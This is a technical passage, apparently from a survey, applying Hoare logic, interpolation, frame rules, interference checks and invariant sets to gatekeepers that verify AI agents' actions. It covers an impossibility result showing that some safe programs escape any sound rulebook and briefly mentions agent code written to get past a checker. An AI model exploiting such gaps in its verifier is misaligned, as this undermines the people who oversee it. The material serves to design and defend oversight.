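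Comparing sp(S₁, P) with wp(S₂, R) also shows whether a failed chain of contracts can be repaired. If a published postcondition does not imply the next precondition, better contracts may still repair the proof. But the proof cannot be repaired if sp(S₁, P) does not imply wp(S₂, R), because some state then satisfies the first and violates the second. S₁ can produce that state, and S₂ can then finish in a state where R is false. For copy and delete starting from n = 1 alone, the intermediate state has n = 1 and ok false.

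With three or more steps, assertions chosen separately may each be admissible but fail to work together. Suppose x starts at 0, the program adds 1 three times, and the goal is x ≥ 0. After the first addition, x ≥ −2 is admissible, since two more additions still reach the goal. After the second, x = 2 is admissible, because it is true there and guarantees that the last addition reaches the goal. But the second addition does not take every state with x ≥ −2 to a state with x = 2. The verifier can avoid this by using strongest postconditions throughout, using weakest preconditions throughout, or computing all the assertions together.

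### Craig interpolation

The strongest postcondition may describe thousands of values that no later step needs, and the weakest precondition may include cases that the program never reaches. Interpolation is a way to look for a simpler assertion between the two. Rümmer (2026) reports in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* that many automated verification tools now use it to infer assertions.

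Suppose A describes the start and the first step, C describes what the rest of the program requires, and A implies C. A *Craig interpolant* is a formula I such that A implies I, I implies C, and I contains only symbols that occur in both A and C, apart from general ones such as + and ≤. The restriction on symbols makes I an assertion about the state between the first step and the rest of the program. For example, let n₀, n₁ and n₂ be the number of backups before copy, between copy and delete, and at the end. A contains n₀ and n₁, and C contains n₁ and n₂, so n₁ is the only one of the three that I can contain.

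In practice, a solver tries to prove that a bad run is impossible. For copy and delete with ok true, it would assume that n₀ = 1, that n₁ = n₀ + 1, that n₂ = n₁ − 1, and that the run ends badly, with n₂ ≤ 0. The parts of these assumptions that the proof needs are:

| Source | Inequality |
|---|---|
| start | 0 ≤ n₀ − 1 |
| copy | 0 ≤ n₁ − n₀ − 1 |
| delete | 0 ≤ n₂ − n₁ + 1 |
| bad end | 0 ≤ −n₂ |

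Adding all four inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so there is no bad run. Adding only the two from the start and the copy gives 0 ≤ n₁ − 2, or n₁ ≥ 2. This interpolant gives the intermediate assertion n ≥ 2.

Rümmer proves that this works for linear inequalities in general. The solver multiplies each inequality by a nonnegative number before adding. Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear programming, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the inequalities contradict each other over the real numbers. The sum for the first part of the program follows from that part and contradicts the sum for the second part. Any variable that remains in the first sum must cancel against the second, so it occurs in both parts. Problems that depend on the variables being integers need further proof rules.

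An interpolant taken from a proof mentions only variables that the proof used. Even if the state contained a thousand other values, the four inequalities above would still give n ≥ 2. But the verifier needs a successful proof first, and a different proof can give a different assertion.

Rümmer illustrates this with a program for Fibonacci numbers. It starts with a = 0 and b = 1, and each pass sets a to the old value of b and b to the old value of a + b. After two passes, a must not be negative. Between the passes, "b ≥ 1" and "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" are both interpolants, and neither implies the other. To get an assertion for each point between steps, a solver can compute a *sequence interpolant*, in which each assertion together with the next step implies the next assertion. For this program, one such sequence is a + b ≥ 1 before the first pass, b ≥ 1 after it, and a ≥ 1 after the second.

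Interpolants can also require logical features that a tool doesn't support. Suppose a step writes to one cell of an array, and the rest of the program fails only if two different cells have changed. The obvious intermediate assertion is that the new array differs from the old one in at most one cell. Rümmer points out that in the standard theory of arrays, every interpolant for this problem contains a quantifier, such as "there is a position and a value such that …". A solver restricted to formulas without quantifiers cannot express any of them, although extensions of the theory remove this obstacle.

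### When no assertion can be written down

In *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, Cook (1978) distinguished two reasons why Hoare's rules may fail to prove a true triple. The verifier may be unable to prove an implication between two assertions, or the assertion language may have no formula for an assertion that the proof needs.

Cook calls an assertion language *expressive* if it has a formula for the strongest postcondition of every program and every precondition written in the language. He proved that if the language is expressive, and the verifier may use every true formula of the language without proving it, then Hoare's rules prove every true triple. This is called *relative completeness* because the rules are complete relative to those assumed formulas. For a sequence S₁; S₂, expressiveness provides a formula for sp(S₁, P), which can serve as the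 intermediate assertion. The resulting triples for S₁ and S₂ concern shorter programs, so by induction the rules prove both, and the rule of composition combines them.

Arithmetic with addition but without multiplication is not expressive. Let the variables be integers, and let programs and assertions use integer constants, +, −, = and <, with quantifiers allowed in assertions. (Subtraction adds nothing essential, because w = z − x means w + x = z.) The first part of the program multiplies x by y through repeated addition:

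```
z := 0; i := 0;
while i < y do (z := z + x; i := i + 1)
```

The second part subtracts x from z again, i times:

```
while 0 < i do (z := z − x; i := i − 1)
```

For x = 3 and y = 4, z rises through 3, 6 and 9 to 12 while i rises to 4, and then both return to 0. The triple with precondition y ≥ 0 and postcondition z = 0 is true, and both assertions are easy to write in the language. But no intermediate assertion in this language can join the proofs of the program's two parts.

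Suppose there were an intermediate assertion I that used only addition. In a state with y ≥ 0 and i = y, I must be true if z = x·y, because the first part can produce that state. It must be false if z ≠ x·y, because the second part would then end with z ≠ 0. Replacing i by y throughout I therefore gives a formula that, for y ≥ 0, is true exactly when z = x·y, which defines multiplication using only addition.

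No formula that uses only addition can define multiplication. Presburger found an algorithm that decides whether any given statement of arithmetic with addition alone is true. If such a formula existed, one could translate every statement about addition and multiplication into a statement about addition alone and decide it with Presburger's algorithm. But no algorithm decides all statements about both operations.

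Cousot also discusses a poorer language, whose only operations are adding and subtracting 1. The difficulty already appears there for a loop that moves the contents of X into Y one unit at a time. The proof needs the assertion that X + Y equals the original value of X, but the language can't express addition. A richer language solves this problem but creates a new one.

| Operations in the language | What it cannot express | Can an algorithm decide which statements are true? |
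|---|---|---|
| adding and subtracting 1 | x = X + Y | yes |
| addition | z = x·y | yes |
| addition and multiplication | nothing that Cook's theorem needs | no |

The language is expressive because, with both addition and multiplication, one number can encode an entire run of a program. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no system of axioms that a computer can check proves all the language's truths, so no actual verifier can have all the truths that Cook assumes are available.

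For a particular program, though, the remedy can be modest. Frade and Pinto verify their own Fibonacci program by adding a symbol Fib to the assertion language, together with the equations that define it. The same can be done for the two loops. Add a relation M(x, i, z), meaning that z is the sum of i copies of x, and give the verifier two facts about it, for i ≥ 0:

- M(x, 0, z) holds exactly when z = 0.
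- M(x, i + 1, z + x) holds exactly when M(x, i, z) does.

The intermediate assertion is now "i ≥ 0 and M(x, i, z)". Every pass of either loop preserves it, by the second fact. When the second loop ends, i is 0, so z = 0 by the first fact. The verifier needs no other facts about multiplication.

### Certificates with too small a vocabulary

The same thing can happen with a simple certificate format. Suppose the company's format records only the number of backups, so assertions can mention n but not ok. The repaired plan runs check, the test restore, between copy and delete. Copy can leave either n = 2 with ok true or n = 1 with ok false, so an assertion about n alone has to permit both values. It then also holds when n = 1 and ok is true. From that state, the run would pass check, and delete would remove the only backup.

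Copy never produces that state, but no assertion about n alone can exclude it while still permitting n = 1. This format therefore has no admissible assertion between copy and check, and the verifier must reject the plan even though it is safe. A more careful proof or a better prover would not help, because somebody has to add ok to the vocabulary before the assertion "n ≥ 1, and if ok then n ≥ 2" can be written.

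This kind of gap exists if there are two states that the vocabulary cannot distinguish, one that the first step can produce and one from which the next step can go wrong. No assertion in the vocabulary can then join the two steps, because whatever holds in one state holds in the other. In the backup example, the two states are n = 1 with ok false and n = 1 with ok true. If the vocabulary distinguishes only finitely many kinds of state and there is no such pair, a list of the kinds that the first step can produce is an admissible assertion.

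The test does not detect the problem with the two loops. Addition-only arithmetic can distinguish any two particular states by giving the values of their variables, but it has no single finite formula that separates all the good states from all the bad ones.

The safety rule is therefore a poor guide to the vocabulary a certificate format needs. In the backup example, the rule mentions only n, so a format designed around it would leave out ok, whose value matters because of what a later action does.

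### The finite-rulebook theorem

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an impossibility result for the other half of Cook's distinction, where the rule can be stated in the language but no verifier can establish every case. In the paper's setting, an AI assistant submits whole programs to a gatekeeper, which can read the code and has unlimited time. A *rulebook* is a finite program that accepts or rejects proposed certificates. Every check finishes, but the search for a certificate may go on forever. A rulebook for permitted programs is *sound* if it never certifies a forbidden program.

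For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", Pérez-Acle proves that a rulebook can certify exactly the unsafe programs, but none can certify exactly the safe ones. The certificate for an unsafe program is the number of steps after which it breaks the rule, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. For safe programs, the proof uses a program that simulates an arbitrary computation and then performs the forbidden operation. This program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. If a rulebook certified exactly the safe programs, the gatekeeper could search for a certificate while also running the computation. Either the search or the computation would eventually finish, and the gatekeeper would know whether the computation ends. This would solve Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Cook had used much the same reasoning to show that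 no system of checkable axioms proves all true triples, since {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never finishes.

Two other rules are harder to certify: the program's published output must not depend on a secret bit, and the program must eventually answer every request. For either rule, no rulebook can certify exactly the programs that comply or exactly the programs that violate it.

Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program, q, that a given sound rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept for q itself, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rulebook certified q, then q would be unsafe and the rulebook unsound. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and q is safe. The length of q is that of the rulebook's checking program plus a constant. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can follow this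 argument and extend the rulebook to certify q, but the extended rulebook does not certify some other safe program.

The theorem shows that every sound rulebook omits some safe program. Yet for any given safe program, there is a sound rulebook that accepts it, namely the one that accepts only that program. The difficulty for the person writing that rulebook is finding out that the program is safe.

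The theorem also does not give a probability that a deployed agent will cause harm, or show that gatekeeping is hopeless. It assumes that the agent submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time; that the rule concerns the program's visible behaviour; and that each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. The backup example does not meet the first assumption, because its plan consists of a few fixed actions with known effects. A verifier that tracks n and ok can decide every question about the plan by calculating the two ends.

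A time limit also makes the rules decidable, but checking them can be slow. Suppose a checker always answers correctly whether a program performs the forbidden operation within T steps. Pérez-Acle builds a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Apart from simulation overhead, the checker must take about T steps on this program, because if it answered earlier, the program would have time to make the answer wrong. In the worst case, then, an infallible advance check is no faster than running the program in a sandbox for all T steps.

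A gatekeeper can still work without recognising every safe program. It can use any checkable set that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden program, just as a proof can use any intermediate assertion within the allowed range. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel, admits programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

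Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but missed 30.2% of those of length 24. Running them for 128 steps or more missed none. These figures exclude programs whose status the analysis could not settle. Random instruction sequences are a poor stand-in for code that an AI agent writes, especially code written to get past a checker. The simulations still support the paper's interpretation that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones.

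Pérez-Acle recommends phrasing requirements, where possible, as something the program visibly does. A rulebook can certify every case of "completes a test restore before the first deletion", because a finite record of the run is enough to prove it, but for arbitrary programs no rulebook can certify every case of "never leaves the company without a backup". The test-restore requirement is weaker, however, since a program that meets it could still delete the copy it has just tested.

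## Facts that are lost or changed between steps

The model of the backup example includes the fact that no action changes ok, and so far only the agent's actions have changed n. If the contracts omit the fact about ok, a safe plan may have no proof. If something else changes n, the company can lose its last backup even though every triple is true and every implication holds.

### What a postcondition leaves out

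Suppose the migration script restores from the new copy if something goes wrong, so migrate now requires "n ≥ 1 and ok". Check lets the run continue only if ok is true, so its postcondition can be "n = 2 and ok". The next step is delete, with the contract {n ≥ 2} delete {n ≥ 1}. The chain fails at migrate because n ≥ 1 does not imply ok.

A step that deletes the new copy instead of the old one also reduces n from 2 to 1, so it satisfies the same contract, but it leaves ok false. A verifier that has only the contract therefore can't rule out that ok is false after the step.

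The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs, has a similar example. The method increment1 adds 1 to counter1, and its postcondition is that counter1 has grown by 1. A caller sets counter1 and counter2 to 0 and then calls increment1. The verifier proves that counter1 is now 1, but it cannot prove that counter2 is still 0.

### The rule of constancy

If the verifier has the program text, it can see which variables a step changes. The *rule of constancy* uses this information:

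from {P} S {Q} infer {P and R} S {Q and R}, provided that S changes no variable that occurs in R.

The rule works because the truth of R depends only on the values of the variables in it. The delete step changes n but not ok, so with ok as R, the rule gives {n ≥ 2 and ok} delete {n ≥ 1 and ok}, and the chain to migrate holds again.

Without the side condition, one could take n = 2 as R and "prove" that n is still 2 after the deletion. But the condition is stricter than necessary. The step x := x + 1 preserves x ≥ 0, but the rule does not apply because the step changes x, so one must prove this fact separately. Apt and Olderog point out that which variables a program changes can depend on its starting state, so they use a larger set of variables that one can read off the program text.

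Reynolds explains in *Separation Logic* (2002) that the rule is vital for verifying large programs because it lets people prove a short contract that mentions only the variables a step uses, and add unrelated facts later.

### Lists of what a step may modify

The verifier may have no program text for a tool call. The contract then needs a *frame condition*, the part of a specification that defines what a step leaves unchanged. For increment1, this could be a postcondition that counter2 keeps its old value. But a large program has too many variables to list them all this way, and whoever specifies increment1 cannot see some of them.

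Listing what the step may change is more practical. With the clause "assignable counter1" in the contract, OpenJML treats everything else as unchanged, and the proof about counter2 succeeds. OpenJML also checks that the method assigns only to listed locations. It rejects any other assignment, even one that stores the value already there, so the check does not depend on the values the program computes.

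If a contract has no such clause, OpenJML assumes that the method may change everything. This default is safe, but it makes later proofs very difficult. After each call to a tool without a frame condition, a gatekeeper with the same default could no longer rely on any fact about the state that earlier steps had established, unless the tool's postcondition restates it.

### Shared memory and the frame rule

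The rule of constancy assumes that different names refer to different things. In shared memory this can be false. Write [x] for the contents of the memory cell whose address is x. The step [x] := 4 stores 4 in that cell and changes neither the variable x nor the variable y. So the side condition allows "cell y contains 3" as R, and the rule gives

{cell x exists and cell y contains 3} [x] := 4 {cell x contains 4 and cell y contains 3}.

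If x and y are both 100, the step overwrites the 3, and the triple is false. This is *aliasing*, where two names refer to the same place. Files can have the same problem, since two paths may lead to the same file.

Adding x ≠ y to the precondition fixes this example, but the approach scales badly. Reynolds considers a program that reverses a linked list in place. Its proof needs an assertion that the program's two working lists share no cells. If the program must also leave a third list unchanged, the assertion has to rule out sharing between that list and each of the other two.

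*Separation logic*, which Reynolds developed with Peter O'Hearn and others, builds these conditions into a new connective. The *separating conjunction* P * Q is true if the memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, such that P is true of one part and Q of the other. The assertion x ↦ 3 describes a part that consists of cell x alone, with contents 3, and x ↦ − leaves the contents open. O'Hearn's *frame rule* replaces the rule of constancy:

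from {P} S {Q} infer {P * R} S {Q * R}, provided that S changes no variable that occurs in R.

In the example, it gives

{x ↦ − * y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}.

If x = y, the precondition is false, because one cell cannot belong to both parts. So the triple is true.

The frame rule is sound because a true triple {P} S {Q} in separation logic, unlike one in Hoare's logic, guarantees that S never accesses a missing cell when started in a memory that satisfies P. Suppose the memory consists of a part h₀ that satisfies P and a separate part h₁ that satisfies R. S could run on h₀ alone, so on the whole memory it does to h₀ what it would have done there alone and leaves h₁ untouched. If S finishes, Q is true of what h₀ has become, and R is still true of h₁.

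The precondition must mention every existing cell that the step uses, so it also limits which cells the step can affect. Reynolds reports a result by Yang that if we know only one true triple about a step, the frame rule, the rules of consequence and two rules for handling variables are enough to derive every triple that follows from it.

Separation does not help if two structures overlap by design. In another of Reynolds's examples, a procedure copies a tree whose two branches share some cells. Its contract guarantees that the branch it copies will still represent the same expression, but it could rearrange the shared cells and damage the other branch. Reynolds suggests a stronger contract, under which every property the existing cells had before the call still holds afterwards.

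### Interference and stable assertions

A frame condition limits what a step does to the state, but other processes, people and agents may also change the state. If one of them acts between two steps, the joint triple no longer applies.

Suppose migrate again requires only n ≥ 1, and the company has a clean-up job that deletes one backup whenever n ≥ 2. The job never deletes the last backup, so it obeys the safety rule on its own. But if n = 2 and the job runs between check and delete, the job reduces n to 1 and delete then reduces it to 0.

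An assertion P is *stable* under an action T if T preserves it whenever T can run, in other words if

{P and pre(T)} T {P}

is true, where pre(T) is T's precondition. This formula comes from Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, who speak of the invariance of P under T. For example, x ≥ y is stable under x := x + 1, but x = y is not. The clean-up job has the precondition n ≥ 2 and subtracts 1 from n, with the following effect on the repaired backup chain:

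| Assertion | Place in the chain | Stable under the clean-up job? |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | before copy | yes, because the job cannot run |
| n ≥ 1, and if ok then n = 2 | between copy and check | no, n can fall to 1 with ok true |
| n = 2 | after check | no, n falls to 1 |
| n ≥ 2 | before delete | no, n can fall to 1 |
| n ≥ 1 | before and after migrate | yes |

An assertion is stable under any action that changes nothing it mentions. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for multi-agent systems, separates an agent's local state, such as its context window, from environment state, which other agents can modify. The agent's record that n = 2 is local, so no other agent alters it, but n belongs to the environment, so the record becomes false if another agent changes n. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes tracking the source of each observation. If the source changes,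 the system discards, refreshes or annotates the old observation when it prepares the next prompt.

### Testing for interference

To prove a parallel program correct, Owicki and Gries first prove each process as if it ran alone, with an assertion before every statement and one at the end. Then they check that each assertion is stable under every assignment and every indivisible step of the other processes. (Assertions inside an indivisible step need no check, because no other process can run there.) If all the checks succeed, the proofs are *interference-free*. Then, if two processes with triples {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂} run in parallel from a state that satisfies P₁ and P₂, and the run terminates, the final state satisfies Q₁ and Q₂.

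The test avoids examining every order in which the steps might occur. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but the test requires only 220 checks, because it compares each of the 11 assertions in each process with each of the 10 steps in the other.

In one of their examples, x starts at 0, one process adds 1 and the other adds 2, and each addition is indivisible. The obvious proof of the first process starts from x = 0, which is not stable under the other addition. Owicki and Gries weaken the assertions to allow for the possibility that the other process has already acted:

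{x = 0 or x = 2} x := x + 1 {x = 1 or x = 3}

{x = 0 or x = 1} x := x + 2 {x = 2 or x = 3}

These assertions are all stable. For instance, the second process adds 2 only when its own precondition holds. If "x = 0 or x = 2" also holds at that point, x must be 0, and adding 2 makes it 2, which still satisfies the assertion. At the end both postconditions hold, so x = 3.

If the additions are not atomic, both processes can read 0 before either writes, in which case x ends as 1 or 2. *S-Bus* (2026) deals with the same failure when two language-model agents read a shared item, each prepares a valid change, and one silently overwrites the other's work.

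### Locking, weakening and checking again

The backup plan fails this test because the plan itself is flawed. The clean-up job can cause a run to end with n = 0.

A *lock* would keep the clean-up job from running between the check and the delete. While the agent holds it, n = 2 does not have to be stable. But the lock works only if everything that can delete a backup respects it, including people with direct access to the storage. It also makes other processes wait, possibly for minutes if the agent has to reason before it acts.

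Weakening the assertion cannot fix this plan, though it worked for the two additions. From any state with n ≥ 2, the clean-up job can reduce n to 1 if it runs enough times. So every stable assertion that is true after check must allow n = 1, where delete is unsafe. The company could instead change the job so that it runs only when n ≥ 3. Then n ≥ 2 is stable, and the original chain holds.

The agent could also check n ≥ 2 again just before deleting. This shortens the gap between *time of check* and *time of use* (security researchers abbreviate the problem as TOCTOU), but the clean-up job can still run in what remains of it. To close the gap, the check and the action have to form one indivisible step. Owicki and Gries write such a step as "await B then S", which waits until B is true and then runs S before anything else can happen. Their rule is:

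from {P and B} S {Q} infer {P} await B then S {Q}.

With n ≥ 1 as P and n ≥ 2 as B, this gives

{n ≥ 1} await n ≥ 2 then delete {n ≥ 1}.

The unstable assertion n ≥ 2 now occurs only inside the indivisible step, and the assertions before and after that step are stable. The clean-up job must also combine its check and deletion into one indivisible step, or the agent could delete a backup between them.

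If the job has already reduced n to 1, the await statement may wait forever. An agent would do better with a tool that deletes if n ≥ 2 and otherwise reports a refusal, so that the agent can skip the deletion and continue. Owicki and Gries considered await too powerful to implement efficiently in general, but a storage service only needs to support the condition n ≥ 2.

### Measurements in AI agents

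There is little research on this gap in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only two papers in its category for the problem.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that make several tool calls in a row. They labelled 66 tasks from an existing benchmark by hand and found 56 in which a later call relies on something that an earlier call read and that could have changed since. The count shows how many tasks allow such a change, but not how often the change causes harm.

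Lilienthal and Hong also merged pairs of calls into single tools, so the model no longer reasoned between them. In one test environment, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. They describe the merged calls as atomic, but a change could still occur in the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the tool blocks other processes. Together with two other defences, merging reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. If these percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the difference is only about three runs. The main model was GPT-4o, so current agents may behave differently.

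*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. While an agent was planning, the page's layout or a value such as a price could change, or a time limit could expire. Three agents resisted the layout changes because they selected page elements by identity instead of by screen position, but none resisted changed values or expired time limits. For example, an agent asked to buy a ticket for at most $600 could click the right button after the price had risen to $700.

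For one of the agents, Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that checks for page changes just before each action and stops the action if it finds any. Over ten runs of each case, the share of cases with a failure fell from 100% to 0%. Merely warning the model about page changes in its prompt made no measurable difference. The monitor cut the gap between observing the page and acting on it from around 10 seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds. It could not eliminate the gap, because browsers have no operation that checks a page and acts on it in one uninterruptible step. Jiang and colleagues propose an operation in which the agent submits an action together with a precondition, and the browser performs the action only if the precondition still holds.

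Agents can also interfere with each other. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents at the same time on a cluster of servers. One had to find and repair every service that used a faulty software image. The other had to prepare a trial version of one service with the same image as the original. The second agent checked which image the service used before the first repaired it, and the first listed the services before the trial version existed. Both reported success, but the trial version had the faulty image. It would have had the correct image if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order. The agents never wrote to the same object, so assigning each agent its own objects to modify would not have prevented the error.

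On ten workloads with conflicts of this sort, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents wait for each other's locks, and was only 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time. Another method let the agents work freely and restarted them if a check at the end found that anything they had read had changed. It was 0.93 times as fast as running one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

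The restarts add a lot of overhead partly because this method reacts to any change in a value. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) similarly counts an agent's output as stale if another agent has written a different value between the first agent's read and write. Jiang and colleagues' monitor can also stop an action because of a harmless change, such as an advertisement refresh. Stability only requires the assertion to remain true. If n falls from 4 to 3, the agent's value is out of date, but n ≥ 2 is still true and the deletion is safe.

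Lyu and colleagues' own system instead notifies an agent of a change and lets the agent's language model decide whether the change matters. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, with correctness within 5% of that baseline. However, its guarantee depends on the model's judgement, and a low-cost model misjudged the relevance of a notification in 5% of trials. If the action has a written precondition, such as n ≥ 2, an ordinary program can evaluate the precondition to decide whether the change matters.

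## Sequences with no fixed end

The repaired backup plan has four steps, so its proof needs three intermediate assertions. An agent that looks after a database for months instead chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one, so nobody can write the assertions in advance. Loops raise the same difficulty because the number of passes may depend on the input, and Hoare's solution for loops also works for agents.

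### The loop rule

Hoare's rule for loops is:

from {P and B} S {P} infer {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

The loop runs S as long as B is true. According to the premise, a pass that starts with P true also ends with P true. So if P holds before the loop, it holds after any number of passes, including none. The loop stops only when B is false, which gives the "not B" in the conclusion.

In Hoare's division program, x = r + y·q holds when the loop starts. Each pass, which subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, preserves this equation, because it implies

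x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q).

The loop rule therefore gives x = r + y·q and r < y when the loop ends, and the rule of composition joins this to the proof for the two assignments before the loop.

The rule proves only partial correctness, but this hardly matters for an agent with no planned end, because the aim is to keep every state along the way acceptable.

### One assertion for every joint

An assertion I is an *inductive invariant* of a set of permitted actions if

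{I and pre(a)} a {I}

is true for every action a in the set, where pre(a) is the action's own precondition. This is the formula for stability from the previous section, now applied to the agent's own actions as well as to everyone else's.

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) lists the three things a verifier has to prove about a loop invariant: the initial state satisfies it, each pass preserves it, and it implies the safety requirement. For an agent, "each pass" becomes "each permitted action". The same assertion then serves as the intermediate assertion between every two consecutive actions, however long the sequence gets. An agent with 30 tools needs 30 proofs of preservation, whether it makes ten calls or ten million, and adding a tool requires one more proof.

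The safety rule is often not inductive, even if no run breaks it. Suppose the company lets an agent add and delete backups indefinitely, and keeps a counter c of the deletions the agent may still make.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| add | none | adds 1 to n and 1 to c |
| delete | c ≥ 1 | subtracts 1 from n and 1 from c |

At the start, n = 1 and c = 0. Both actions change n and c by the same amount, so n = c + 1 in every reachable state. Since c never drops below 0, the safety rule n ≥ 1 always holds.

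But n ≥ 1 is not an inductive invariant. The state with n = 1 and c = 1 satisfies it, and delete may run there, which leaves n = 0. No run reaches that state, but nothing in the assertion n ≥ 1 excludes it. The remedy is to strengthen the assertion to

n ≥ c + 1 and c ≥ 0.

Adding or deleting a backup does not change n − c, and delete runs only when c ≥ 1, so both actions preserve this assertion. The assertion also implies n ≥ 1.

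The assertion "n = c + 1 and c ≥ 0" would also work, and it describes the reachable states exactly. But it becomes false if an employee makes an extra backup by hand without raising the counter, whereas n ≥ c + 1 still holds.

### Safe now, but too late to stop

A state can satisfy the safety rule even when a later violation is unavoidable. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between meeting a constraint at one moment and being able to meet it at all future times.

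For example, a car 45 m from an obstacle is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The safety rule is that the distance d to the obstacle never falls below 0. Every second, a controller proposes either to hold the speed or to brake, and a verifier accepts or rejects the proposal. At speed v, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop.

| Action for 1 s | Distance left | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop |
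|---|---|---|---|
| hold speed | 25 m | 20 m/s | 40 m |
| brake | 27.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m |

A verifier that only checks whether the action causes a collision accepts both. But after a second at constant speed, the car can no longer stop in time, and even with full braking it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

The assertion d ≥ v²/10 means that the car can still stop. It holds at the start because 45 ≥ 40. If a verifier requires every action to preserve this assertion, it rejects holding the speed and accepts braking.

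Braking always preserves the assertion. In t seconds of braking, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance both shrink by vt − 2.5t² metres, so the margin d − v²/10 stays the same, here 5 m. Holding the speed at v reduces the margin by v metres per second. At 20 m/s, the car could do this for only a quarter of a second before the margin ran out. After three seconds of braking from 20 m/s, the car is moving at 5 m/s and is 7.5 m from the obstacle. The verifier can then accept one second at constant speed, which leaves exactly the 2.5 m the car needs to stop.

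Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same invariant for a train at position x that must not pass a point e. If B is the braking rate, the invariant is x + v²/2B ≤ e. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate at rate A only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e,

where T is the longest possible time until the next decision. The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating for time T, and the last is its stopping distance from the new speed. In the terms used earlier, the condition is the weakest precondition of accelerating for time T, with the invariant as the goal.

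A learned controller can then choose any acceleration, and a *shield* overrides those that fail this test. The safety proof does not depend on how the controller chooses. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses an invariant of this kind to make a car's safety proof independent of its controller's choices in the same way.

The weaker assertion d ≥ 0 can pass all three checks if the model contains a mistake. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a model in which the environment places the obstacle anew in every cycle, always far enough away for the car to stop. This was meant to exclude obstacles that appear right in front of the car. But even if the car fails to brake, the environment still moves the obstacle back, so the verifier can prove a faulty controller safe. They give conditions on the invariant that prevent such a proof.

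### Controlled invariant sets

The braking verifier relies on two facts: the actions it accepts preserve the invariant, and every state that satisfies the invariant has at least one acceptable action. A set of states with the second property is called *controlled invariant*. From each state in the set, some permitted action leads to a state that is also in the set.

This is hardly a problem for the backup agent's gatekeeper, because refusing a request leaves n and c unchanged. But a moving car keeps getting closer to the obstacle no matter what the verifier refuses. Some computer tasks are more like the car. If a gatekeeper stops an agent halfway through rewriting a live database, the company is left with a half-converted database.

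Bertsekas (1972) calls these sets "strongly reachable" in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*. In his setting, a disturbance also affects each step, and the controller knows only which disturbances are possible. For a set Z of states, he defines R(Z) as the states in Z from which some permitted control keeps the next state in Z, whatever the disturbance. He proves that a set X is strongly reachable exactly when R(X) = X.

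This suggests a way to find the largest controlled invariant set within a region: remove every state from which no control keeps the system inside the region, then do the same with what remains, and so on. For the car, the region is d ≥ 0. Each round adds a second of look-ahead and raises the distance that the car needs at 20 m/s:

| Seconds without a collision | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
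| 1 | 17.5 m |
| 2 | 30 m |
| 3 | 37.5 m |
| 4 or more | 40 m |

After four rounds the distance stops growing at v²/10. Stopping the calculation early would be dangerous, because a verifier with only one second of extra look-ahead would still accept driving at constant speed for a second. That action leaves the car 25 m, so it can avoid a collision for one more second but not for two.

The rounds do not always lead to the right set. Suppose a machine chooses a whole number of litres of fuel once, with no upper limit, then burns a litre per step and fails when the tank is empty. For any number of steps, some choice lasts that long, so the initial state survives every round, but no choice lasts forever. Bertsekas constructs examples of this problem and proves that it cannot occur under a compactness condition. With finitely many states and controls, the condition holds and the procedure finishes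 after finitely many rounds.

*Robust constraint satisfaction* (Kerrigan, 2000) states that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if its initial state lies in an invariant set. So, conversely, if the agent can stay safe indefinitely, a suitable set of states exists, although the verifier may be unable to find it or describe it in its assertion language.

### Recursive feasibility and backup plans

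A controller can search for a safe plan at every step instead of calculating a large invariant set in advance. In *model predictive control*, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. The danger is that a plan may exist at one step but not at the next. A controller has *recursive feasibility* if a solution to its planning problem at one step guarantees a solution at every later step.

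*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the standard method of requiring every plan to end in a controlled invariant set, called the terminal set. After carrying out the first action, the controller can extend the rest of the plan by one action that keeps the system in the terminal set, so it always has at least one valid plan. The argument assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly.

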